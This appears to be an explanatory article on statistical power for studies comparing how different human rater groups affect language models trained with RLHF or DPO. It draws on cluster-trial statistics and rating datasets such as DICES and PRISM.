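# Statistical power for detecting how rater groups change trained model behaviour

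## How rater judgments train a model, and what statistical power means

Companies that build chatbots tune their language models on human judgments. People called *raters* read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Each such choice is a *comparison*. Training on these comparisons makes the language model, called the *policy*, more likely to produce responses like the ones the raters chose.

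Raters differ in age, nationality, politics and other ways, and these differences may affect how a model trained on their judgments behaves. To test this, a researcher can have two groups of raters judge the same set of responses, then train one model on each group's judgments. The researcher gives both models the same new prompts and compares their behaviour, for instance how often each refuses a request.

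Suppose one model refuses more often than the other. The difference between the rater groups may not be the cause, because two models trained on different raters from the *same* group would also refuse at somewhat different rates, and so would two models trained on identical data with different random seeds. (The seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.) A study has to distinguish the effect of the group from this other variation. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. Here it depends on how many raters judged, how many comparisons each made, how many models the researcher trained and how well the researcher measured them.

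### From ratings to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking was broken down into comparisons between pairs. The team used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is high when raters would probably like the response. Finally, the model being tuned, called the policy, wrote responses to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted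 the policy towards higher scores.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its last stage uses no human labels, so a group's comparisons affect the finished model only through the reward model. The people who write the example answers also influence the finished model, so an experiment meant to isolate the effect of comparisons would start both groups' models from the same imitation-trained model.

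Ouyang and colleagues stated that these preferences came from a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, which is some evidence that the result did not depend on the particular people hired. But the two models differed greatly in quality, and the team wrote that inputs on which people disagree needed more work.

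To learn scores from choices, the reward model needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater chooses $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give an even chance, and the probability approaches one as the first reward pulls ahead of the second. Training searches for the rewards under which the choices that raters actually made are most probable.

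The policy stage trades reward against distance from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the best possible policy under that trade-off as

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the starting model. The formula gives a rough idea of *transmission*, which is how much a difference in raters' preferences changes the trained policy's behaviour. If two groups' reward models disagree by $d$ about the gap in reward between two responses, the log-odds of producing one response over the other differ by $d/\beta$ between the two ideal policies. The same disagreement among raters can therefore change behaviour a lot or a little, depending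 on $\beta$, which has nothing to do with the raters. Actual training only approximates these ideal policies.

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to do without a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry rule needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it drops out. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy, the starting model and the raters' choices:

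$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

with $y_w$ the response that the rater chose and $y_l$ the one that the rater rejected. Minimising it raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. This is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. RLHF trains two networks in turn on the way from comparisons to policy, each with its own chance variation, whereas DPO trains one.

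### Why a lenient rater leaves the model unchanged

Some people give high marks to nearly everything. Write the score that rater $i$ gives to a response as $s_i(x,y)=u_i(x,y)+a_i$, where $a_i$ is the rater's general leniency and $u_i$ is everything else. When the same person scores two responses to one prompt, the difference is

$$s_i(x,y_1)-s_i(x,y_2)=u_i(x,y_1)-u_i(x,y_2),$$

and the leniency has gone. Add a full point to every score that a rater gives, and each of that rater's comparisons comes out as before. A reward model or a DPO policy trained on those comparisons receives exactly the same data.

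Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt imply the same choice probabilities and lead to the same optimal policy. A group could therefore rate medical answers harshly and jokes leniently without affecting training, as long as it shifts its ratings equally for all responses to a given prompt. A gap in average ratings between two groups, however significant, does not by itself predict any difference between the models trained on them, because such a difference requires the groups to differ in *which* response they prefer.

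A rater's leniency cancels only if the same person scores both responses. If a dataset compares one rater's score for $y_1$ with another rater's score for $y_2$, the difference in their leniency, $a_i-a_j$, remains and looks like a preference. Short rating scales cause a milder problem, since a very lenient rater may give both responses the top mark and turn a usable comparison into a tie. Leniency towards only rude responses counts as a preference here, and training will pick it up.

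*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) makes the same separation in its statistical model of human judgments of automatic summaries. Annotators can differ in how harsh or generous they are and, separately, in which summarisation system they prefer. Comparing one annotator's scores across systems removes their overall harshness or generosity and leaves only their preference.

### Significance, power and the minimum detectable effect

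A study of two rater groups produces an estimate, such as the percentage-point difference in how often the models refuse. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of this estimate across many repetitions of the entire study. The usual convention is a two-sided test at the 5% level, which in a large sample counts an estimate as statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the true difference is zero, this happens in 5% of studies.

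Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two dialogue systems. If 65% of people prefer system B, a study that asks 100 people will find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a study that asks 25 people will find one only about 30% of the time. Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum acceptable power.

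Power always refers to an effect of some particular size, and nobody knows the true size beforehand. It is more convenient to ask how large an effect would have to be for the design to detect it with 80% power. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, defined this quantity for the evaluation of social programmes and showed that it is a multiple of the standard error. Estimates scatter around the true effect in a bell curve. For 80% of them to land beyond the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors past it:

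$$\text{minimum detectable effect}\approx(1.96+0.84)\times\text{standard error}=2.8\times\text{standard error}.$$

Bloom favoured one-sided tests, which lower the multiple to about 2.5, because officials want to know whether a programme does what it should. With rater groups, either model might be the more cautious one, so the two-sided multiple of 2.8 is appropriate. Bloom (2006), in *The Core Analytics of Randomized Experiments for Social Research*, notes that 2.8 holds above about 20 degrees of freedom and that the multiple grows below that. For two groups, the degrees of freedom are the number of independent units minus two.

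An estimate can be statistically significant and still smaller than the minimum detectable effect, as MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains. Any estimate between 1.96 and 2.8 standard errors qualifies. The minimum detectable effect describes the true effects that a design can reliably find, so if it is large and a result is non-significant, a real difference could easily have been missed. It also suits finished experiments because calculating it requires only the standard error. Card and colleagues warn against computing a study's power from the effect it observed, since that figure is as noisy as the observation.

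### The standard error of a difference between two groups

A *rater pool* is the particular sample of raters from one group whose judgments form one training set. Suppose a researcher recruits $S$ separate pools from each group and carries out $K$ training runs on each pool, with a new seed every time. The estimate is the difference between the two groups' average behaviour, and its variance (the standard error squared) is

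$$\mathrm{Var}=2\times\left[\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pool}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}{S\times K}\right].$$

The 2 is there because each group brings its own noise, which the formula takes to be equally large in both.

*Pool variance*, $\sigma^2_{\text{pool}}$, is how much a trained model's behaviour varies with which members of a group the researcher happened to recruit. Fifty French raters are a sample of French people, and another fifty would have made different choices. Repeating the training on the same raters' judgments does not reduce this variance, so the term is divided only by $S$.

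*Run variance*, $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$, is the variation between training runs that use the same data but different seeds. Each trained model is a new draw, so the run-variance term shrinks as the total number of models in the group, $S\times K$, grows. The size of $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ has to be measured.

*Evaluation error*, $\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}$, arises because the researcher tests each model on a finite set of prompts and relies on an imperfect judge, human or automatic, to classify the responses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) divides it into a part due to which questions are in the test and a part due to randomness in the model's answers. Adding questions reduces both parts, while asking each question several times reduces only the second. Asking both models the same questions also helps, because they will often refuse the same prompts, and this shared variation cancels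 when the models are compared.

Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller's standard error tripled once he allowed for this. Common practice still does not seem to account for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's 2026 finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

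The formula assumes that evaluation error is independent for each model. But when all models answer the same prompts, a group difference specific to those prompts recurs in every run, and only using more prompts will average it out.

In a hypothetical example, the outcome is the refusal rate, which has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between pools, 2 between runs and 2 from evaluation.

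| Design for each group | Models per group | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pool, 1 run | 1 | 5.8 points |
| 1 pool, 10 runs | 10 | 4.4 points |
| 1 pool, unlimited runs | unlimited | 4.2 points |
| 10 pools, 1 run each | 10 | 1.8 points |

Training ten times on one pool takes as many runs as training once on each of ten pools, but it gives a standard error more than twice as large. With only one pool ($S=1$), the variance cannot fall below $2\sigma^2_{\text{pool}}$, whatever the computing budget. With ten pools, the minimum detectable effect is about 5.5 points. This is a little more than 2.8 standard errors because that multiple is slightly too small for 18 degrees of freedom.

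The same limit applies to medical trials that randomise whole clinics or villages. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows that when the number of these clusters is fixed, adding patients to each one improves precision only up to a ceiling. Some effects therefore cannot be reliably detected, however many patients join. Here, each rater pool corresponds to a cluster and each training run to a patient.

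A study with one pool per group also provides no information about how large the pool variance is. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, objected on this ground to a trial in Thailand that had tested a treatment for depression in one hospital and usual care in another, with 41 patients in each. Subtracting the two conditions from the two hospitals leaves zero degrees of freedom for estimating how much hospitals vary. Any difference in outcomes could be due to the treatments or the hospitals, and no analysis of the 82 patients can separate the two.

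With only one pool of raters per group, the spread among the runs leaves out the noise from which raters happened to be in each pool. In the example above, with ten runs per group, using that spread alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, when the correct figure is 4.4. The two groups' models would then differ "significantly" more than half the time, even if the groups had the same preferences on average. Statisticians call this mistake pseudo-replication, which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as independent units. The ten runs do support the narrower claim that these two *datasets* produce different models, but they don't show whether other members of the same groups would have produced the same difference.

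### Raters inside a pool

Pool variance depends on how the pool is made up. Let $R$ raters make $m$ comparisons each, and consider one feature of their choices, such as how often they pick the more cautious response. People have steady leanings, which vary from one rater to another with variance $\tau^2$. The rest of the variation, between one person's separate comparisons, has variance $\omega^2$. If raters are independent of each other, the average for the pool has the variance

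$$\frac{\tau^2}{R}+\frac{\omega^2}{R\,m}.$$

This has the same structure as the earlier formula, one level down. Adding raters reduces both terms, but adding comparisons from the same raters reduces only $\omega^2/(Rm)$, so the variance never drops below $\tau^2/R$.

The share of the total variation that lies between raters is the *intraclass correlation*, $\rho=\tau^2/(\tau^2+\omega^2)$. With it, the same variance becomes

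$$\frac{\tau^2+\omega^2}{R\,m}\times\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The fraction in front is what $R\times m$ independent judgments would give. The bracket is the *design effect*, the factor by which the number of judgments has to grow to make up for several coming from the same rater. (Bloom uses the term for its square root, the factor for the standard error.) The design effect as defined here equals one if every rater makes a single comparison or if raters have no steady leanings. In Bloom's example, with 100 observations per cluster and an intraclass correlation of 0.10, it is almost 11, so 1,100 judgments from eleven raters would give only slightly more precision than 100 judgments from 100 different people.

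The number of comparisons in a dataset is thus a poor guide to its precision. Steen and Markert point out that a study with 100 summaries and three judgments per summary could have used three annotators or 300, and only 26 of the 95 evaluations they surveyed described their design fully enough to tell. They also simulated studies in which the competing systems were equally good. When three annotators judged everything and the analysis treated their judgments as independent, about 40% of trials showed a significant difference, instead of the intended 5%. An analysis that models the annotators corrects this error rate, but power still drops sharply when there are few annotators.

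The effect of raters' average choices on the model's behaviour also depends on transmission. As a rough approximation, suppose that a shift of one unit in a pool's preferences moves the policy's behaviour by $t$ units. A true difference of $d$ between the groups then produces a difference of $t\times d$ between the models, and the pool variance is $t^2$ times the variance above. Weak transmission shrinks both the signal and the noise from rater sampling but leaves run variance and evaluation error unchanged, so more runs and more prompts are worth having. If transmission is strong, rater sampling is the main limit on power.

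Under the same approximation, the pool term, $\sigma^2_{\text{pool}}/S$, falls as the total number of raters in the group, $S\times R$, rises, and it is the same whether 500 raters form one pool or ten pools of 50. The researcher needs more than one pool to estimate the pool variance. With ten pools, however, each model learns from a tenth of the data, which may weaken transmission or make the runs less stable.

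Researchers can estimate $\tau^2$, $\rho$ and the difference in preferences between two groups from ratings alone, before training a model. They need trained models to estimate run variance and transmission.

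## How many raters it takes to measure disagreement in safety ratings

Estimating how much raters vary requires many people's ratings of the same material, and such data are rare. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) notes that most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item. With so few, nobody can tell whether a split vote reflects two groups with different views or one unusual person.

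The DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) has many ratings for each conversation. It contains two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In DICES-990, each of 990 conversations received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in India and the United States. In DICES-350, each of 123 raters in the United States judged all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last response, on harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". About 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and the rest "unsure".

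The team then removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This filter could also hide real variation, because someone who calls everything safe may be lenient rather than careless. The remaining 104 raters included 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. DICES-350 therefore has 36,400 overall ratings, but no ethnic group has more than 25 raters.

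### Simulating a significance test

Collecting ratings in every combination of items and raters would cost too much, so researchers simulate them. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, wanted to know how many items ($N$) and how many ratings per item ($K$) it takes to show that one AI system matches human judgment better than another. They did not use DICES. Their seven datasets include Stanford Toxicity, in which five people rated each of 107,620 social media comments on a five-point scale. The simulation works as follows:

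1. Fit one distribution to the items' average ratings and another to the spread of ratings within an item. A draw from each gives an artificial item with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$.
2. For each of $N$ artificial items, draw $K$ "human" ratings from a normal curve with that mean and standard deviation, moving any value beyond the end of the scale back to the end.
3. Draw $K$ ratings for system A from the same curves, which makes A an ideal imitation of the humans. For system B, first shift each item's mean by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
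4. Calculate how much further B's average rating lies from the human average than A's does:

$$\Gamma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(|\bar B_i-\bar G_i|-|\bar A_i-\bar G_i|\Big),$$

 where $\bar G_i$ is the average human rating of item $i$. This metric is a difference in mean absolute error, or MAE.
5. Repeat all this thousands of times. Then do the same with A's and B's items shuffled together, which shows how large $\Gamma$ gets by chance when the systems are equally good. The p-value of one simulated study is the share of these chance results that are at least as extreme as its own.

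Homan and colleagues count a design as large enough if the average p-value is below 0.05, which is a weaker standard than 80% power. If results are normally distributed with the same spread whether or not there is a true difference, an average one-sided p-value of 0.05 means that the true effect is about 2.3 standard errors from zero. A two-sided test would then have roughly 64% power, and reaching 80% would take about 45% more independent data.

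The table gives the smallest total number of ratings ($N\times K$) that met the standard under MAE. This total applies separately to the humans and to each system. The fitted ratings run roughly from 0 to 1, so a shift of 0.1 is about a tenth of the scale.

| Dataset | Shifts up to 0.05 | Shifts up to 0.1 | Shifts up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Toxicity | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 20,000 | 4,000 | 200 |
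| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 40,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| MultiDomain Agreement (offensive tweets) | 100,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic tweets) | 100,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | not reached | 100,000 | 10,000 |

For shifts up to 0.1, the best use of the budget was 100 ratings per item on every dataset except Measuring Hate Speech, where it was ten. On Stanford Toxicity, that means 20 comments with 100 ratings each. The team concludes more generally that MAE requires at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items.

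Many ratings per item help because MAE takes the absolute value of each item's error before averaging, so chance errors don't cancel out as items are added. Ratings of a single comment's toxicity have a standard deviation of about 0.2. With five ratings on each side, the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.13 from chance alone, while the typical shift that makes B worse is about 0.06. Both systems therefore look wrong on nearly every item. With 100 ratings on each side, the standard deviation of the gap falls to 0.03, and the shift becomes visible.

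Homan and colleagues report that a metric that counts the items on which A beats B gains more from extra items than from extra ratings per item. Their tables show this mainly for large shifts. On Stanford Toxicity, the best $K$ for that metric was 5 with shifts up to 0.2, but again 100 with shifts up to 0.1. The figures for large $K$ are also extrapolations from the normal curve that the team assumed, because nobody has collected 100 ratings of each toxicity comment.

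### When the same people rate every item

The 2024 simulation draws every rating independently. In real datasets, the person who rates one item usually rates others as well, and a strict person is strict throughout. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, therefore resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. They used three sampling schemes:

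- **Crossed sampling** (S1) draws a set of items and a set of raters, and takes every chosen rater's rating of every chosen item. This requires data like DICES-350, in which everyone rated everything.
- **Independent sampling** (S2) draws items, then draws a fresh set of raters for each item from the people who rated it. Nothing connects a rater's judgment of one item with the same person's judgment of another.
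- **Batched sampling** (S3) draws batches of items, then draws items and one set of raters within each batch. It suits Stanford Toxicity, where the same people rated a batch of 20 comments.

All three schemes draw with replacement, so the same rater or item can appear more than once. System A's ratings come from the same items as the human ratings, with newly drawn raters. System B's ratings are similar, except that the simulation replaces a fraction of them at random (30% in the main results).

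Accounting for which rater gave each rating raises p-values because of the design effect. Independent sampling treats each rating as if it came from a new person, so the variance between raters, $\tau^2$, is divided by all $N\times K$ ratings. In crossed sampling, the same $K$ people rate all $N$ items, so $\tau^2$ is divided only by $K$. Chance results therefore vary more, which makes a given difference between systems harder to distinguish from chance. For a fixed number of ratings, using more raters and fewer items reduces this variation.

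This table compares the schemes at the smallest budget that reached significance. "Accuracy" is how often a system's label matches the humans' after taking the most common label for each item.

| Data and metric | Independent raters | Tracked raters |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, MAE | 1,000 ratings, best $K$ = 40, p = 0.020 | 1,000 ratings, best $K$ = 100, p = 0.032 |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 ratings, best $K$ = 40, p = 0.019 | 5,000 ratings, best $K$ = 40, p = 0.045 |
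| Toxicity, MAE | 500 ratings, best $K$ = 9, p = 0.011 | 1,000 ratings, best $K$ = 20, p = 0.034 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings, best $K$ = 1, p = 0.035 | 2,500 ratings, best $K$ = 1, p = 0.009 |

On DICES with MAE, the best design changes from 25 conversations with 40 ratings each to 10 conversations with 100 ratings each. Since 100 was the largest $K$ tested, the best value could be higher. Ignoring raters also matters more as the difference between the systems shrinks. When only 20% of system B's ratings were random, 25,000 independently drawn DICES ratings were enough to detect a significant difference in accuracy, but with crossed sampling even 50,000 were not.

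The toxicity figures deserve less trust. Each comment has only five raters, so a sample of 20 repeats the same five people. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that drawing more raters than a dataset has is a poor substitute for recruiting them. When they cut DICES down to five raters, its p-values behaved much like those for the toxicity data. The increase from 9 to 20 ratings per comment supports the general point that tracking raters raises the number required, but the figure of 20 is too unreliable to use for planning a study.

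### Fewer ratings per item, more people

Earlier work on human evaluation had found that typical studies were too small. Card and colleagues examined papers in which people rated competing systems on Likert scales (ordered scales such as 1 to 5), all from a 2019 language-processing conference. Of the experiments, 57% had three ratings per item and 69% used 100 items or fewer. They used several large datasets to estimate how much raters and items vary, then simulated studies of different sizes. At the higher variance found in most of these datasets, studies with three raters and 100 items had adequate power only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. At lower variance, studies with 100 items needed at least ten ratings per item to detect a difference of 0.05.

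Steen and Markert found that power dropped with few annotators even though every simulated study had the same number of judgments: three per summary on 100 documents, from between 3 and 75 people. They also found that, for a fixed number of judgments, collecting one per summary on many documents is better than collecting several on fewer. This differs from the advice to collect 100 ratings per item because the two results concern different quantities. Steen and Markert compare the systems' average scores, where errors in different items' ratings cancel. MAE compares each item's rating with the human average for that item, so errors add up. The same contrast appears within the 2026 results, where the best design for accuracy on the toxicity data had one rating per comment. How many ratings an item needs therefore depends on whether the study is about individual items or an average over them,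 but the number of different people matters in both cases.

Some researchers choose the number of raters by checking when an agreement score stabilises. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) repeatedly draws three raters per item, then four, and so on, to find the smallest number at which agreement varies little from draw to draw. This is a sensible check on the agreement score, but it does not show that the study could detect a difference between two systems or two groups.

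### Comparing groups of raters instead of systems

All of these simulations compare systems. Pandita and colleagues leave demographic subgroups to future work, and their numbers do not carry over directly to comparisons between rater groups. Each rater can judge both systems, so a person's general strictness cancels out when the systems are compared. In a comparison of two groups, each rater belongs to only one of them, so every difference between individual raters adds noise to the result. The raters are also divided among the groups, so a total of $K=100$ spread evenly over five ethnic groups gives 20 people per group.

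The difference between the averages of two equally large groups has twice the variance of a single group's average, which is $\tau^2/R+\omega^2/(Rm)$, where $m is now the number of conversations that each of the group's $R$ raters judges. Suppose that the share of conversations a person marks as unsafe has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points within each group (an assumed figure, not an estimate from DICES). If a third of all ratings are "unsafe", as in DICES-350, a comparison of its 23 Black and 25 white raters has a minimum detectable effect of about 16 points. Treating their 16,800 ratings as independent would give 2 points.

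Under the same assumptions, detecting a difference of 5 points with 80% power would take these numbers:

| Conversations per rater | Raters per group | Ratings per group |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | about 250 | about 89,000 |
| 20 | about 310 | about 6,200 |
| 5 | about 480 | about 2,400 |
| 1 | about 1,390 | about 1,390 |

Asking each person to rate 350 conversations instead of 20 saves only about 60 raters per group but multiplies the total number of ratings by 14. About 20 conversations per person is a reasonable compromise if recruiting costs more than rating. The calculation assumes that each rater sees a random sample of conversations. If everyone sees the same few, the result may apply only to those conversations.

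Even very large datasets can have too few raters from some groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses more than 100,000 conversation–rater pairs, but only ten of the raters identified as Indigenous. With the 20-point spread assumed above, ten raters would be enough to detect only differences of about 20 points or more, even if the comparison group's average were known exactly.

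A researcher may instead want to know *which* conversations the groups disagree about, which again depends on the number of ratings per conversation. If a third of people consider a conversation unsafe, the smallest difference that can be detected between a group of 23 raters and a group of 25 is about 38 percentage points. Testing 350 conversations at the 5% level would also produce about 17 significant results even if the groups did not truly differ on any of them. The researcher would therefore need a stricter threshold, which would make the smallest detectable difference even larger.

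DICES raters judged single responses, so a gap between two groups' "unsafe" rates mixes views about particular content with general strictness, and adding raters does not separate the two. General strictness cancels out when raters compare two responses. A researcher could subtract each person's overall "unsafe" rate and test whether one group is stricter about some topics, such as race, than about others, but this only approximates a preference between two responses to the same prompt. A study of trained models should estimate $\tau^2$ from comparisons, since the spread in safety ratings could be much larger or smaller than the spread in preferences.

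### Raters who disagree with themselves

The term $\omega^2$ covers all variation among one person's ratings, including changes of mind about the same item. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such changes in two datasets with roughly 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One PRISM rater gave the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

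It is unclear how often people score the same response inconsistently. The team classified 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical prompt and response differed by 15 points or more, with an average gap of 35. But they selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often people repeat a score. For similar prompts in PRISM, the rate of inconsistency is 20% of 683 pairs in the main results but 55% of about 44,000 pairs in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold. In that check, the rate is almost the same for loosely similar prompts as for the closest matches, which would be strange if it measured changes of mind. More likely, many pairs had similar prompts but different responses, which is a good reason to give different scores.

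The PluriHarms evidence on wording is easier to interpret, but it comes from only three pairs of prompts, which one researcher had judged to be the same request in different words. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

The paper's best-known figure, stated in its abstract, is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, this filter removes half of the raters rather than a few unreliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters at the median of an inconsistency score, repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent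 half, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% could be the 17 prompts out of about 91, or both counts together, 28, out of about 150. In the second case, the figure would combine two opposite filters, and removing the inconsistent raters alone would flip the label for about 11% of prompts.

The inconsistency score divides the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. It does not measure whether people repeat their answers. Someone who considers one privacy prompt harmless and another dangerous gets a higher score than someone who considers both dangerous, although both may hold stable views. The more consistent half of participants rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The team interprets this as a bias towards leniency among inconsistent raters, but a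 low score may partly reflect a view that whole themes are harmful. Filtering raters by such a score could therefore remove some of the differences in opinion that a comparison of groups is meant to measure.

Real inconsistency reduces power most when each person makes few comparisons. Suppose raters choose at random in a fifth of their comparisons. Any difference between the groups' choices shrinks to 80% of its size, and so does the spread between individual raters. If each person makes many comparisons, that spread is the main source of noise, so power hardly changes. If each person makes only one or two, most of the noise doesn't shrink, and the study needs up to $1/0.8^2\approx1.6$ times as many raters. Inconsistency would also distort a comparison between groups if one group were more inconsistent than the other. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological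 traits explained almost none of the variation in their score among 97 raters, though they cannot rule out small effects.

A direct way to check raters' consistency is to show them some items twice. The team suggests repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Judging one person's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeated items, which is impractical if people make only 20 comparisons each. But a study of groups needs only each group's average consistency, which one or two repeats per person can provide.

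## What models trained to predict ratings learn about rater groups

A difference between two groups' ratings can affect a policy only if a model learns it. Reward models learn from people's choices, and several teams have studied a similar task, in which a model learns to predict the rating a person will give a text. Their results give some idea of how much information about groups remains after the first stage of training.

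### Learning the group or learning the person

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five sets of ratings by people in the United States. Each set records the raters' gender, age, race and education.

| What people rated | Texts | Raters | Ratings | Raters in the new-rater test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | 53 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 53 |
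| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | 102 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-350) | 350 | 104 | 36,400 | 25 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | 297 |

The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the rating that a particular person gave a particular text, using the kind of output layer that reward models use. The input was the text alone, the text with the rater's four characteristics, the text with an identifying number for the rater, or all three together. The team trained each version 30 times with different seeds and scored it by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones. Average scores were roughly between 0.2 and 0.5, so even the best models often got individual ratings wrong.

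Adding demographics improved predictions on all five tasks when the texts were new but the raters had appeared in training. Adding each rater's identifying number improved them much more, and including demographics as well brought no substantial further gain. When the raters were new, demographics made almost no difference. If a model had learned how a group such as older women rates emails, demographics should have improved its predictions for new raters in that group.

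Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the models were using demographic profiles to identify individual raters. Only one rater in the intimacy data was a multiracial man aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, so that profile identifies him as well as an ID number does. The team therefore compared raters with unique profiles to raters with common ones. Adding demographics improved predictions mostly for raters with unique profiles, with no consistent or substantial gain for the others.

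This is good evidence that models learn individuals more readily than groups, but it provides little evidence about race. In four of the five datasets, all the most common profiles belong to white raters. The sentiment comparison used only one common profile, white women in their fifties with some college education, and knowing this profile could help the model only if these women rated differently from everyone else. Orlikowski and colleagues also consider that people with rare profiles may have had more distinctive experiences, but they find the name-tag explanation more likely because the identifying numbers helped so much.

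The 30 runs appear to share a single division of the raters into training and test sets, so the confidence intervals show how much scores vary between runs, but not how much they would vary with different test raters. The new-rater test for safety had 25 people. The appendix also lists 123 safety raters instead of 104, which suggests that the 19 people whom the DICES team had rejected for poor work stayed in the data. Some of them had given every conversation the same label, so a model with access to their identities can predict their labels perfectly.

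### Weak prediction and real group differences

A rater characteristic can predict individuals' ratings poorly even when the group averages differ reliably. Poor prediction therefore doesn't show that the groups barely differ, or that reward models trained on their ratings would be nearly the same.

Suppose 65% of one group and 75% of another call a comment offensive. The best guess for any person in either group is "offensive", so knowing the group would not increase the share of labels predicted correctly. But a study with one judgment each from about 325 people per group would have 80% power to detect the ten-point difference.

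A reward model can learn such a difference because it gives scores, which can differ between groups even when rankings don't. If the same percentages were choices between two responses, the Bradley–Terry rule would give reward gaps of 0.62 for one group and 1.10 for the other, and both reward models would rank the responses the same way. With $\beta=0.1$, the log-odds of the two ideal policies would differ by 4.8, although this might be hard to see in their behaviour if both already produced the favoured response nearly every time.

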